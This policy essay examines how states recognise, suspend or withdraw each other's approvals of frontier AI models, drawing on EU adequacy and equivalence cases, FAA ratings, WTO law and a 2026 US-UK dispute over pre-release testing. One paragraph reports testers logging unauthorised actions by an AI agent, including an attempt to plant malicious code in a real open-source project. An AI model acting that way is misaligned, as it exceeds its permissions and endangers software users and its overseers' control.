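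The European Commission openly weighs foreign policy when it makes financial equivalence decisions. It has less freedom in decisions about personal data, but it still chooses which countries to assess. Its 2017 criteria for choosing them included "the overall political relationship" with the country (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club*). Many countries have modelled their laws on the GDPR without receiving an adequacy decision. The United States, which has no general privacy law of that kind, has received three, each covering only companies that certify their own compliance.

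*Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that outsiders know very little about how the EU chooses countries or assesses them. This criticism is only partly fair. The GDPR lists what the Commission must examine, and the EU's privacy regulators publish their guidance and their opinion on each draft decision. But the Commission does not publish its internal assessment, and the criticism of how it chooses countries is harder to answer.

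### What recognition is worth

A company can send personal data from the EU to a country without an adequacy decision, but it has to add standard clauses to its contracts or get regulators to approve its group's internal rules. An adequacy decision removes that work. To estimate what this is worth, Ferracane and colleagues used a gravity model, the standard tool for studying trade between pairs of countries. In its simplest form, the model predicts that trade rises with the size of the two economies and falls with distance:

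trade = constant × (size of economy 1 × size of economy 2) ÷ distance

The researchers tested whether digital trade exceeded what such a model would predict after the EU granted adequacy. Their data ran from 1995 to 2020, a period with 14 decisions. They allowed for anything that affected all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, permanent features of each pair of countries, and any steady trend in the pair's trade. The last adjustment matters because the EU may favour countries whose digital trade with it is already growing.

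Their preferred estimate compares digital sectors, such as telecoms, IT services and electronic equipment, with all other sectors. For countries other than the United States, the model gave a coefficient of 0.083, which converts into a percentage as

e^0.083 − 1 ≈ 0.087

Digital trade with the EU therefore grew by about 8.7% relative to other trade. For the two American arrangements in the period, the increase was about 8.4%, though with less statistical certainty. In the final version, published in 2026, Ferracane and colleagues put the overall effect at 7% to 9%. They also found that countries with adequacy traded more with one another, because European data can move between them, but only when the United States was one of them.

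The result is not very robust. When the researchers looked at total digital trade without comparing sectors, the decisions for countries other than the United States had no measurable effect. The effect also disappeared when they used a broader definition of digital trade. Their trade data leave out Uruguay and five very small territories, so the non-US estimate rests on a handful of cases. A gain of several per cent is plausible, but the exact figure deserves little weight. An earlier draft from 2023 by Ferracane and colleagues gave a range of 6% to 14%.

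The estimate is also modest because companies without adequacy can send the data another way. Model M's developer might not have an alternative. If State B refuses recognition but lets the developer apply for an ordinary State B licence, the developer loses a few months and pays for a second review. If State B has no ordinary procedure, or has one that never reaches a decision, the developer can't sell in State B at all. State B's leverage therefore depends as much on the options a company has after a refusal as on the size of State B's market.

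### Swiss shares

From January 2018, EU rules required investment firms to trade many shares only on EU venues or on foreign exchanges that the Commission had found equivalent. The rules covered shares that also traded regularly in the EU, including those of large Swiss companies. Without an equivalence decision, European banks and fund managers would have had to stop trading those shares on the Swiss exchange.

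In December 2017 the Commission accepted exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia with no end date. It accepted Swiss exchanges for only one year, although it had found that Swiss rules met the standard. The EU was negotiating a framework agreement under which Switzerland would keep up with changes in EU single market law and accept a new way of settling disputes. The Commission wrote in its decision that it would consider progress towards that agreement when deciding whether to extend equivalence.

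The talks went slowly, partly because Swiss trade unions feared the agreement would weaken wage protections. In December 2018, the Commission extended equivalence by six months. In June 2019, the Swiss government asked for clarifications instead of signing, and the Commission let the decision lapse on 30 June.

Switzerland had prepared for this in November 2018, when its government adopted an ordinance requiring foreign venues to obtain Swiss recognition before trading Swiss companies' shares. On 1 July 2019 it withheld recognition from EU venues, which then had to stop trading those shares. The move, which looked like retaliation, allowed European firms to go on trading the shares lawfully in Zurich, because the EU's own rule exempted shares that traded in the EU only occasionally.

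EU venues, mostly London platforms, had handled roughly 30% of trading in Swiss shares. Nearly all of that business moved to the Swiss exchange, and the market kept working normally. The EU had therefore hurt its own trading platforms and helped the exchange it was pressuring. Investors lost the benefit of competition between venues.

The pressure did not produce the treaty either. Switzerland abandoned talks on the framework agreement in May 2021, and the two sides finished negotiating a different package only in December 2024. The United Kingdom and Switzerland accepted each other's venues in February 2021, after Brexit, and London resumed trading in Swiss shares. In 2024 the EU narrowed its trading rule to shares whose identification codes come from the European Economic Area, so European firms no longer need an equivalence decision to trade Swiss shares in Zurich.

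Switzerland could neutralise the refusal because it controlled where Swiss shares traded. State A would be in a similar position if State B refused Model M over an unrelated dispute. State A could stop its developers from supplying State B at all, which would harm State B's hospitals sooner than the developer.

### Clearing houses in London

The EU has also set time limits on equivalence for British clearing houses, but has extended them each time. When the United Kingdom left the single market at the end of 2020, the London clearing house LCH handled over 90% of cleared trading in euro interest rate swaps, contracts that companies and banks use to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. Although British rules were then nearly identical to the EU's, the Commission granted equivalence for only 18 months, until June 2022. In February 2022 it extended the decision to June 2025,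 and in January 2025 to June 2028.

The Commission was genuinely concerned about financial stability. In a crisis, a clearing house may demand much more collateral from its members, and EU authorities would have limited influence over a clearing house that answered to the Bank of England. The Commission also wanted the business to move to the EU, and a deadline gave banks a reason to move it. But a sudden end to equivalence would have forced European banks to close or transfer very large positions. The EU's markets regulator concluded in December 2021 that refusing to recognise the London services would do more harm than good.

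Banks could see this too, so each extension made them worry less about the next deadline. The EU then imposed a rule on its own firms. Since June 2025, those with large positions in the relevant derivatives have had to keep an active account at an EU clearing house, and the most active have had to put some trades through it. This reduces the EU's dependence on London without the Commission having to make a threat it would not want to carry out. State B could similarly fund a second supplier for its hospitals, which would make any later threat to refuse Model M more credible.

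### Canadian-built aircraft

On 29 January 2026 President Trump announced on social media that the United States was withdrawing certification from Bombardier's Global Express business jets and from all aircraft made in Canada. He said this would last until Canada certified four models made by the American company Gulfstream, and he threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. The FAA had approved the first of the four in 2018 and the last in 2025.

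Canada's regulator may have had sound technical reasons for the delay. The FAA had reportedly given the newest Gulfstream models a temporary exemption from some requirements on ice in the fuel system, and an exemption is a normal reason for closer validation. Even so, a manufacturer that waits years without a decision has a fair complaint.

The American threat had no comparable basis in safety. Nobody alleged a defect in the Canadian aircraft, and Bombardier could not have removed the threat by changing its designs. American law lets the FAA revoke a certificate when safety and the public interest require it, so a revocation to help Gulfstream would have been easy to challenge in court. American airlines also fly many Canadian-built regional jets. A White House official soon told reporters that the president did not mean aircraft already in service, and the FAA did not carry out the general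 withdrawal.

Even so, the episode put Canadian officials in a difficult position. Approving the jets quickly might make foreign buyers wonder whether the officials had finished their tests, while holding out could hurt other Canadian manufacturers. An authority in State B would have the same problem if it were reviewing Model M while State A threatened State B's exporters.

### Who may test American models

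In the US dispute with Britain over AI testing, the United States had the leverage as the developers' home state. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that, according to the company, only American organisations could use the model for now and Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad.

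Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic had given British government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with versions it did not release and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Testing after release can still find faults, but too late for the developer to fix them before anyone can use the model.

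On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

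The evidence fits that last claim poorly, unless the policy was only about who went first. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute had also tested the earlier Mythos 5 while Anthropic was supplying that model only to selected American organisations. It is also unclear whether the White House caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, because the press reported that decision two weeks before it reported the request.

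The White House reversed course within weeks. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the Reuters account, in which the president's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded. The Telegraph report cited no published rule, so the White House could presumably make the same request again.

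### Why access is a form of recognition

Recognition usually runs in one direction, with State B accepting State A's work. But State B can check that work only if its specialists can examine the model, which before release is on the developer's computers in State A. By letting them examine it, State A accepts that they are competent, that they will keep secrets and that their findings deserve attention. This is very close to recognising them as assessors, and State A can refuse to do it.

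A refusal leaves State B with three poor options: accept State A's licence without checking it, keep Model M out until it can test the product on sale, or admit the model and hope it is safe. The order of testing can have the same effect as a refusal. If State A takes 30 days, as the American framework allows, and the developer launches on day 31, State B has no time to test before release, even though State A has not formally refused anything.

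State B may not be able to rely on State A's results instead. After the June executive order on frontier models, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether the US testing centre could keep publishing its findings. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the government would also have to approve the lists of partners allowed to use the most sensitive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official replied that the government did not approve AI releases and that companies took part voluntarily, but after the June export controls, companies had good reason to treat a request as more than advice.

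Some observers saw the British episode as the start of a trend. The Next Web quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and that a British strategy should not count on the British institute for more than two years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. The October reversal weakens McBride's forecast a little, since the White House gave way to an ally's lobbying, but his underlying point stands because Britain regained its access as a favour.

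Britain also had little to bargain with, because developers could sell their models there whether or not the institute had tested them. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that testing should be mandatory for this reason. State B's licensing law would give it more bargaining power. If State A told the developer not to share Model M with State B's testers, the developer would lose its sales in State B and so would have its own reason to lobby State A. As with other conditions, requiring access for testers would work best if several states did it together.

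### What trade law would forbid

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements contain rules on recognition, and which ones apply depends on how the developer supplies the model. If customers in State B use Model M over the internet, the developer is probably selling a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. If a manufacturer builds the model into a medical scanner and exports the scanner, the relevant agreement is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods.

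Article VII of GATS lets a state recognise foreign licences by agreement or on its own. A state that does so must give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate something comparable, or to show that their licences deserve the same treatment. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade, and it must notify the WTO. Article II, the most-favoured-nation duty, also requires a state to treat services from one member no worse than like services from any other country.

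Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, argues that EU adequacy decisions fall within Article VII because they authorise foreign companies to handle European data. The point is open to dispute, and Mishra applied the article only to the arrangement with the United States, the one that uses certification. No WTO ruling has interpreted the article's main terms. Neither the EU nor any other member has notified an adequacy decision, and Saluste warns that governments are therefore making these arrangements without oversight from other members.

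A further question is whether Article VII would cover Model M's licence, since the article applies to the authorisation, licensing or certification of service suppliers and State A licensed a model. The licence would probably count on Saluste's broad reading, because the developer cannot lawfully supply the service without it, but a panel that read the article more narrowly might disagree.

If the article does apply, it protects State A mainly against unequal treatment. State A would have a good case if State B refused its licence for Model M while accepting licences from State C, whose regime is no better than State A's, but it could complain of very little if State B accepted no foreign licences. The rules therefore give a cautious government a reason not to recognise anyone, since other countries can cite its first favourable decision against it.

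The equivalence clauses in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade leave the decision to the importing state. Under Article 2.7, it must give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, provided it is satisfied that they fulfil its own objectives. Article 6 requires it to accept foreign test results whenever possible, on a similar condition. State B could say that it had considered State A's tests and was not satisfied. State A could ask for an explanation, but it would struggle to win a case on these clauses alone.

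Exceptions give State B even more freedom. GATS allows measures necessary to protect human life and health, as long as the state does not use them to discriminate arbitrarily. It also lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each state is the only judge of its security, but in 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it.

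WTO panels used similar reasoning in 2022 when they ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so an appeal leaves a ruling without legal force. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, but the United States has not joined them.

An honest refusal of Model M on safety grounds would very probably survive a WTO challenge. A refusal like the Swiss one would be harder to defend, because State B would have found State A's rules good enough and refused anyway. But a dispute takes a year or more, and by the time State A won, its developer would have replaced Model M. WTO rules are mainly useful because they oblige State B to treat similar countries alike and give State A grounds to demand an explanation.

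Trade law would be even less useful against the American request over British testing, because the request hardly affected trade. It kept models from the UK institute's testers, but the institute was not buying anything. An informal request can still count as a government measure. In 1988 a panel under the WTO's predecessor held that non-binding Japanese guidance to semiconductor exporters about their sales abroad could break trade rules, because companies had strong reasons to follow it.

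### The case for discretion

Unlike a foreign authority, a government answers to its own residents for their safety. If Model M helps criminals shut down a hospital in State B, voters there will blame State B's ministers, even if State A met every published criterion. Ministers sometimes have to act before the evidence is complete, as other countries' aviation authorities did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. Strict criteria could have forced those authorities to wait.

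Relations between governments can also matter to safety. State B needs to believe that State A would warn it of stolen weights, answer its questions in an emergency and not order the developer to insert a hidden weakness. A hostile state might have excellent licensing rules and still fail to meet any of these conditions. A law that barred State B from considering its relationship with State A would therefore exclude information relevant to safety.

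There was a better security argument for the American request than the official's remark about American companies. A model that finds software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, so a government could reasonably want to repair its own systems before others received it. Testing is also risky. Ticong reports that British testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The testers had turned on internet access and turned off some safeguards, a human reviewer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the laboratory. Washington could have cited these risks to ask for tighter containment, but it had less reason to ask for delay because the testers had also found dangerous behaviour that Anthropic needed to know about.

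Critics of discretion worry most about its effect on incentives. Switzerland lost access even though the Commission had found its rules equivalent. If State A expects the same treatment, it has less reason to spend money on a better AI authority. Political refusals also make real warnings less believable. If State B rejects a model to gain an advantage in a trade dispute, State A's officials may assume that State B's next safety objection is another bargaining move and not investigate it.

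One way to tell a political refusal from a technical one is to ask what the other side could do to end it. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing could fix the aircraft. Switzerland could not have secured renewed equivalence by changing its trading rules, and Bombardier could not have satisfied the White House by changing its jets. The request over British testing falls between these cases. It would end for each model when American testing of that model ended, but neither the British institute nor the developer could control when that happened.

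### Remedies compared

Governments have tried several ways to limit discretion without giving it up.

| Remedy | Existing example | What it helps to prevent | Weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The GDPR's list of what the Commission must examine | Refusals that nobody could have foreseen | Broad criteria allow almost any answer, and very precise ones can reveal what the tests look for |
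| Advice from a technical body before the decision | Opinions from the EU's privacy regulators on adequacy | Ministers presenting a political choice as a safety finding | The advisers need access to the model |
| Written reasons | EU decisions, which courts can review | Unexplained refusals | The reasons may be openly political and the refusal still stand |
| Deadlines | The 15 working days for simpler design changes under the US–EU aviation procedures | Refusal by delay | Officials may rush, and automatic approval could admit a dangerous model |
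| Arbitration | Disputes under the EU–Swiss package negotiated in 2024 | One state judging its own case | A ruling may come after the model is obsolete |

Publishing the criteria is the easiest step, but the United States, the largest AI power, has declined to take it. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that only a select group of companies would know how the government planned to vet models. A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish which dangers it examines, who decides and how long the decision takes.

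The Commission clearly stated the political condition in its decision on Switzerland, and these written reasons did not protect Switzerland. Reasons help more where a court or arbitrator can compare them with a legal standard, as the Court of Justice did in the Schrems cases.

Technical advice is more useful if the advisers publish it before ministers decide. State B's testing body could report that State A's review of Model M was adequate on hacking and biological weapons but inadequate on voter manipulation. The minister could still refuse on other grounds but would have to state them separately. Residents could then see whether the refusal was about safety, and State A's authority would know which part of its review to improve. The European clearing decisions suggest that such advice can influence decisions, since the Commission extended equivalence two months after its regulator warned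 about the harm refusal could cause. But the Commission also had its own reasons to avoid disruption, so it may have planned to extend equivalence anyway.

If State B misses its deadline for deciding on Model M, the safe default is to keep the model off the market. State B should then have to publish what it is still waiting for and refer the case to senior officials in both countries. A rule like this could have shown Gulfstream which evidence Canada still lacked, and given the White House less to complain about. It also prevents State B from asking endless questions to avoid issuing a refusal it would have to defend.

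Arbitrators are unlikely to be able to judge whether Model M is safe, so they should have a narrower task, such as deciding whether State B applied the criteria it had agreed with State A and treated similar countries alike. If it did not, they could order a new decision within a month and let State A suspend a benefit of similar value in the meantime, but they should not be able to order State B to admit the model. The new EU–Swiss package takes a related approach. Either side may respond to a breach with proportionate measures, and the arbitrators can review whether those measures are proportionate.

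None of these remedies would have helped the British testers, because they all apply to the state that decides on recognition. An agreement between States A and B would need a separate clause on access, which could let developers share an unreleased model with both authorities at the same time, under security conditions both had accepted in advance. State A could still hold a model back to repair its own systems, but only for a fixed number of days, and the developer could not release the model until State B had been given the same number of days to test it.

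## How recognition is suspended, withdrawn or lapses

State A may give State B's testers full access today but become a worse regulator later. A new government could halve the licensing authority's staff, or let developers test their own models for biological weapons risks. State B would then want to stop relying on State A's licences, but State B's hospitals and companies would already be using Model M.

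In other fields, recognition has ended when a court annulled it, the authority that granted it repealed it, it expired, the law changed and the agreement was not updated, or the recognising state lowered its partner's rating.

### Annulment by a court

The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's adequacy decisions on Safe Harbour, on 6 October 2015, and the Privacy Shield, on 16 July 2020, because American protection of Europeans' data was not "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Both rulings took effect at once. In 2015 Europe's privacy regulators said that transfers under Safe Harbour were already unlawful, but that they would hold off coordinated enforcement until the end of January 2016. They offered no such delay in 2020. The Court had considered keeping the Privacy Shield in force temporarily but refused, because the GDPR allows some transfers without an adequacy decision,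 for example when a person has consented.

Most companies switched to standard contractual clauses, which bind the American recipient to protect the data. The clauses could not change American surveillance law, so each company had to judge whether the recipient could honour them. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for transferring data under such clauses, and gave it five months to stop. The Commission adopted a replacement for the Privacy Shield that July, before that deadline.

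Companies therefore had no general framework for nine months after the 2015 ruling and for almost three years after the 2020 one. The replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, relies on President Biden's executive order limiting surveillance and setting up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

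Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the new decision. He argued that the Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected all his claims on 3 September 2025. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the court cited several layers of American oversight, including the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes.

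By then the board was barely working because President Trump had dismissed members in January 2025, leaving it short of the three it needs for a quorum. James (2026) reports in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that Trump fired two members without cause, and the case was still in court in November 2026. The dismissals did not affect the judgment because the General Court assessed the situation as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision.

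The blog EU Law Analysis (2025) pointed out that the Court of Justice had previously taken later events into account. The difference may come from how the cases reached court. Latombe challenged the decision directly, and EU judges normally assess such challenges on the facts at the date of adoption. In the Schrems cases, an Irish court asked whether the decisions were still valid. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (CJEU, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), and a year later the Court of Justice had not yet ruled.

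Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data* quotes the General Court as saying that the Commission could suspend, amend or repeal its adequacy decision, or limit its scope, if American law changed. American law did change on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal at will. The FTC punishes American companies that break their promises under the framework. In a letter to the Commission, noyb (2026), the campaign group that Max Schrems founded, pointed out that the adequacy decision refers to the FTC more than 250 times. The group asked for an "orderly" withdrawal in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*.

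Europe's privacy regulators asked only for an assessment, not a suspension, as PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* (2026) notes. Their chair, Anu Talus, made the request in a letter to the responsible commissioner on 31 July (Talus, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). In November a Commission official said the assessment was continuing and that the Slaughter ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Her American counterpart said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. That reply concerns the FTC's powers, but the GDPR also requires the Commission to consider whether a foreign regulator is independent, so noyb has the stronger argument on this point.

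The effect on the Review Court is less clear. Propp and Swire, in *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, argue that the ruling does not destroy it. One reason to agree is that the Supreme Court struck down a limit Congress had placed on the president, whereas the Review Court's protections come from the executive branch. But a president can remove those protections by order, as well as create them.

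Schrems is preparing another challenge. If it reaches the Court of Justice through a national court, the judges may well consider what has happened since 2023. Companies in the framework know that their permission might end, but they cannot know when.

### Repeal by the authority that granted it

The European Commission repealed equivalence decisions for the first time on 29 July 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries* (2019). The decisions covered the rules for credit-rating agencies in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. EU banks and insurers may use an agency's ratings for certain regulatory purposes only if the agency has a legal status that the EU accepts, and equivalence was one way for foreign agencies to obtain that status.

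*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1277* (2019) acknowledges that Canada still met the three conditions it had satisfied in 2012. But the EU had tightened its own law in 2013 and applied the new requirements to foreign regimes from 1 June 2018. Canadian regulators published draft amendments in July 2017 to keep Canada's equivalence status, and the EU's markets regulator advised that these would be enough if Canada adopted them by the deadline. The Canadian regulators postponed the amendments in March 2018 and later put them on hold.

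The Commission repealed the decision 14 months after the deadline, with 20 days' notice. Its reasons closely resembled a line-by-line test. One was that Canada did not ban an agency from rating a company when the same shareholder owned more than 10% of both.

The European Commission's repeal of equivalence decisions on credit ratings, including those for Australia and Singapore, seems to have had very little effect. A&O Shearman's *EU credit rating equivalence decisions repealed* lists Mexico, the United States and Japan as the countries whose agencies had been certified under the equivalence route, and the Commission kept all three countries' decisions. Agencies elsewhere could use "endorsement", in which an agency's EU branch vouches for ratings produced abroad. Singapore's agencies already did this and lost nothing, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies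 in Singapore* (2019). The Commission also granted Australia and Singapore equivalence for financial benchmarks on the same day as the repeal.

The Commission's vice-president, Valdis Dombrovskis, told the Financial Times that the move set "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence" (MercoPress, *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations*, 2019). Some in the industry took it as a warning about British access after Brexit (FIA, *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns*, 2019). But the move is weak evidence that the Commission would repeal a decision that many companies depended on.

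### Expiry

In 2021 the European Commission adopted two adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom, one under the GDPR and one for police data. Each had a sunset clause, which ends a decision on a set date unless the Commission renews it. The UK had just left the EU and could change its privacy law, so the Commission wanted a date by which it would have to review the decisions.

The European Commission's two data adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom were due to expire on 27 June 2025. Parliament was then finishing the Data (Use and Access) Act, which amended British privacy law, and the Commission extended both decisions by six months because it could not assess the new rules in time. It renewed them on 19 December, after an opinion from the privacy regulators and a vote by member states (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). The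 new decisions run until 27 December 2031, and the Commission will review them after four years.

Data transfers continued without interruption, but companies learned the outcome only eight days before the deadline. A cautious company would have prepared standard contractual clauses that it never used.

Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected but still welcome gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) notes that the EU's adequacy decisions for the UK are the only ones with a sunset clause. The decision for the US has none, so it stays in force if the Commission does nothing about the FTC. If it had an expiry date, it would lapse unless the Commission renewed it and explained publicly why the framework still deserved approval.

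### A change in the law that the agreement does not follow

Until 2021, a mutual recognition agreement let Swiss manufacturers sell medical devices in the EU with a certificate from a Swiss assessor. Its chapter on devices referred to EU directives that a new EU regulation replaced on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had revised its own rules to match, effective the same day, according to Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021). The two sides still had to update the chapter.

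The EU refused a full update without a framework agreement, which it had also been seeking when it ended equivalence for the Swiss stock exchange. The trade association Swiss Medtech says the EU had made this condition clear in late 2018. On 30 March 2021 the Commission offered a partial solution that would have kept existing certificates from both sides valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the EU and Switzerland did not agree on it in time.

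Mutual recognition between the EU and Switzerland for medical devices ended on the date of the European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021). From that day, the EU no longer accepted existing certificates from Swiss assessors, new Swiss devices of medium or high risk needed an assessor in the EU, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint a representative there. Switzerland withdrew from the framework talks with the EU on the same day (Sidley, 2021).

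Swiss medical devices lost their recognition in the EU in 2021, when new EU device rules took effect and the Swiss-EU agreement was not updated to cover them. Nobody had found that Swiss devices were less safe, and the two sets of rules were closer than those of most trading partners. An AI developer in State A could lose access to State B in the same way if the two states' agreement cited a particular version of State B's law and State B then amended it. The agreement should therefore cover later versions automatically, unless one side objects within a set period.

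Switzerland had retaliated over its stock exchange, but it did not do so over medical devices because its hospitals needed European ones. A week before recognition lapsed, it changed its rules to keep accepting EU certificates and gave foreign manufacturers time to appoint a Swiss representative. Patients in both Switzerland and the EU could have kept their choice of devices if the EU had done the same.

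The loss of recognition affected companies on both sides of the Swiss border. Swiss Medtech forecast that product development could cost up to 30% more, though the association had an interest in a high figure (Industry Europe's *Switzerland-EU heading for Brexit-style trade clash*). Citeline's *Getting Back On The EU Agenda Is Uppermost For Swiss Medtech Industry* later reported that 1,200 fewer companies were supplying the Swiss market than before. Some foreign manufacturers probably decided that the Swiss market was too small to justify hiring a representative. In February 2026 the Council of the EU published its decision on signing a wider package with Switzerland, which may restore recognition (Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026)).

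### A lower rating

The FAA rates the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or carry passengers under an American airline's flight codes. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team usually spends a week with the foreign authority. The team checks eight elements, including the country's aviation law, its inspectors' training and how it resolves safety concerns. It judges them against the international minimum, not American law. A country that meets the standard on all eight is in Category 1, and a country that fails any of them is in Category 2.

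Before it publishes a low rating, the FAA sends its findings to the other country's aviation authority and holds "final discussions", in which that authority can show what it has corrected. If the rating falls, airlines from that country may keep their existing services but may not add any. The agreements that govern these flights normally require the governments to consult before acting, although either may act at once when it is essential to prevent further breaches.

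The FAA assessed Mexico between October 2020 and February 2021 and downgraded it to Category 2 on 25 May 2021 (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021)). Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States under closer American scrutiny, but could not open new routes. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, so Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights (AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021)).

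The FAA then sent specialists to Mexico several times to help its aviation authority, and restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023 (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)). Three Mexican airlines held about 27% of the market between the two countries in the first half of 2023, down from 32% before the downgrade (Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023)). A freeze of this kind does airlines little harm at first but more each month, because competitors can add flights.

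The FAA's record suggests that its ratings work. Its first assessments found two-thirds of foreign authorities deficient, and by 2022 about 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, according to a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). However, the FAA is judging its own programme, and it removes inactive countries from the list, which could raise the percentage. Mexico is better evidence because its authority corrected the faults the FAA had identified.

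Because the FAA has only two categories, a country that keeps poor records can get the same rating as a country with no trained inspectors. The FAA used three categories until 2000, when it merged the lowest two. In 2022 it tried to add an earlier step, freezing a country's services and refusing its aircraft approvals as soon as the FAA announced a reassessment. It suspended the policy in 2024 after outsiders questioned it. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed a milder version that would add an asterisk to the country's Category 1 rating during the reassessment, without restricting any flights.

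The FAA explained that the asterisk would not mean it had found a problem, but passengers and insurers might still treat it as a penalty. If State B published a similar warning about State A, hospitals might drop Model M before anyone had established that State A's reviews were worse. Without a warning, though, hospitals might sign five-year contracts just before State B withdrew recognition.

### Warning, gradation and people who relied on the decision

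| How recognition ended | Case | Warning | Intermediate steps | People who had relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | Privacy Shield, 2020 | A public lawsuit, but no known date | None | Lost their legal basis at once and turned to contract clauses |
| Repeal | Canadian credit ratings, 2019 | Five years to match new EU rules, then 20 days | None | Could use endorsement |
| Expiry | UK data decisions, 2025 | Four years | A six-month extension, then renewal | No interruption |
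| Agreement not updated | Swiss medical devices, 2021 | More than two years | A three-year transition, offered but not agreed | Swiss certificates lost their validity the same day |
| Lower rating | Mexican aviation, 2021 | About seven months of assessment and talks | A freeze, with help to recover | Kept existing flights |

Advance warning helped only when the people who received it could act. The Canadian regulators could have finished their amendments, but Swiss manufacturers could not make their government sign a treaty.

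Companies were disrupted least when they had another lawful way to continue. The credit-rating repeal caused almost no disruption because endorsement was available, but Meta still received a record fine after relying on the clauses that replaced the Privacy Shield. State B can provide an alternative by keeping its own licensing procedure open to foreign developers while it recognises State A. It would then have to pay specialists who may have little to do in most years. If it closed its testing team and relied on State A's reviews, it could no longer review Model M itself, and withdrawing recognition would mean switching the model off.

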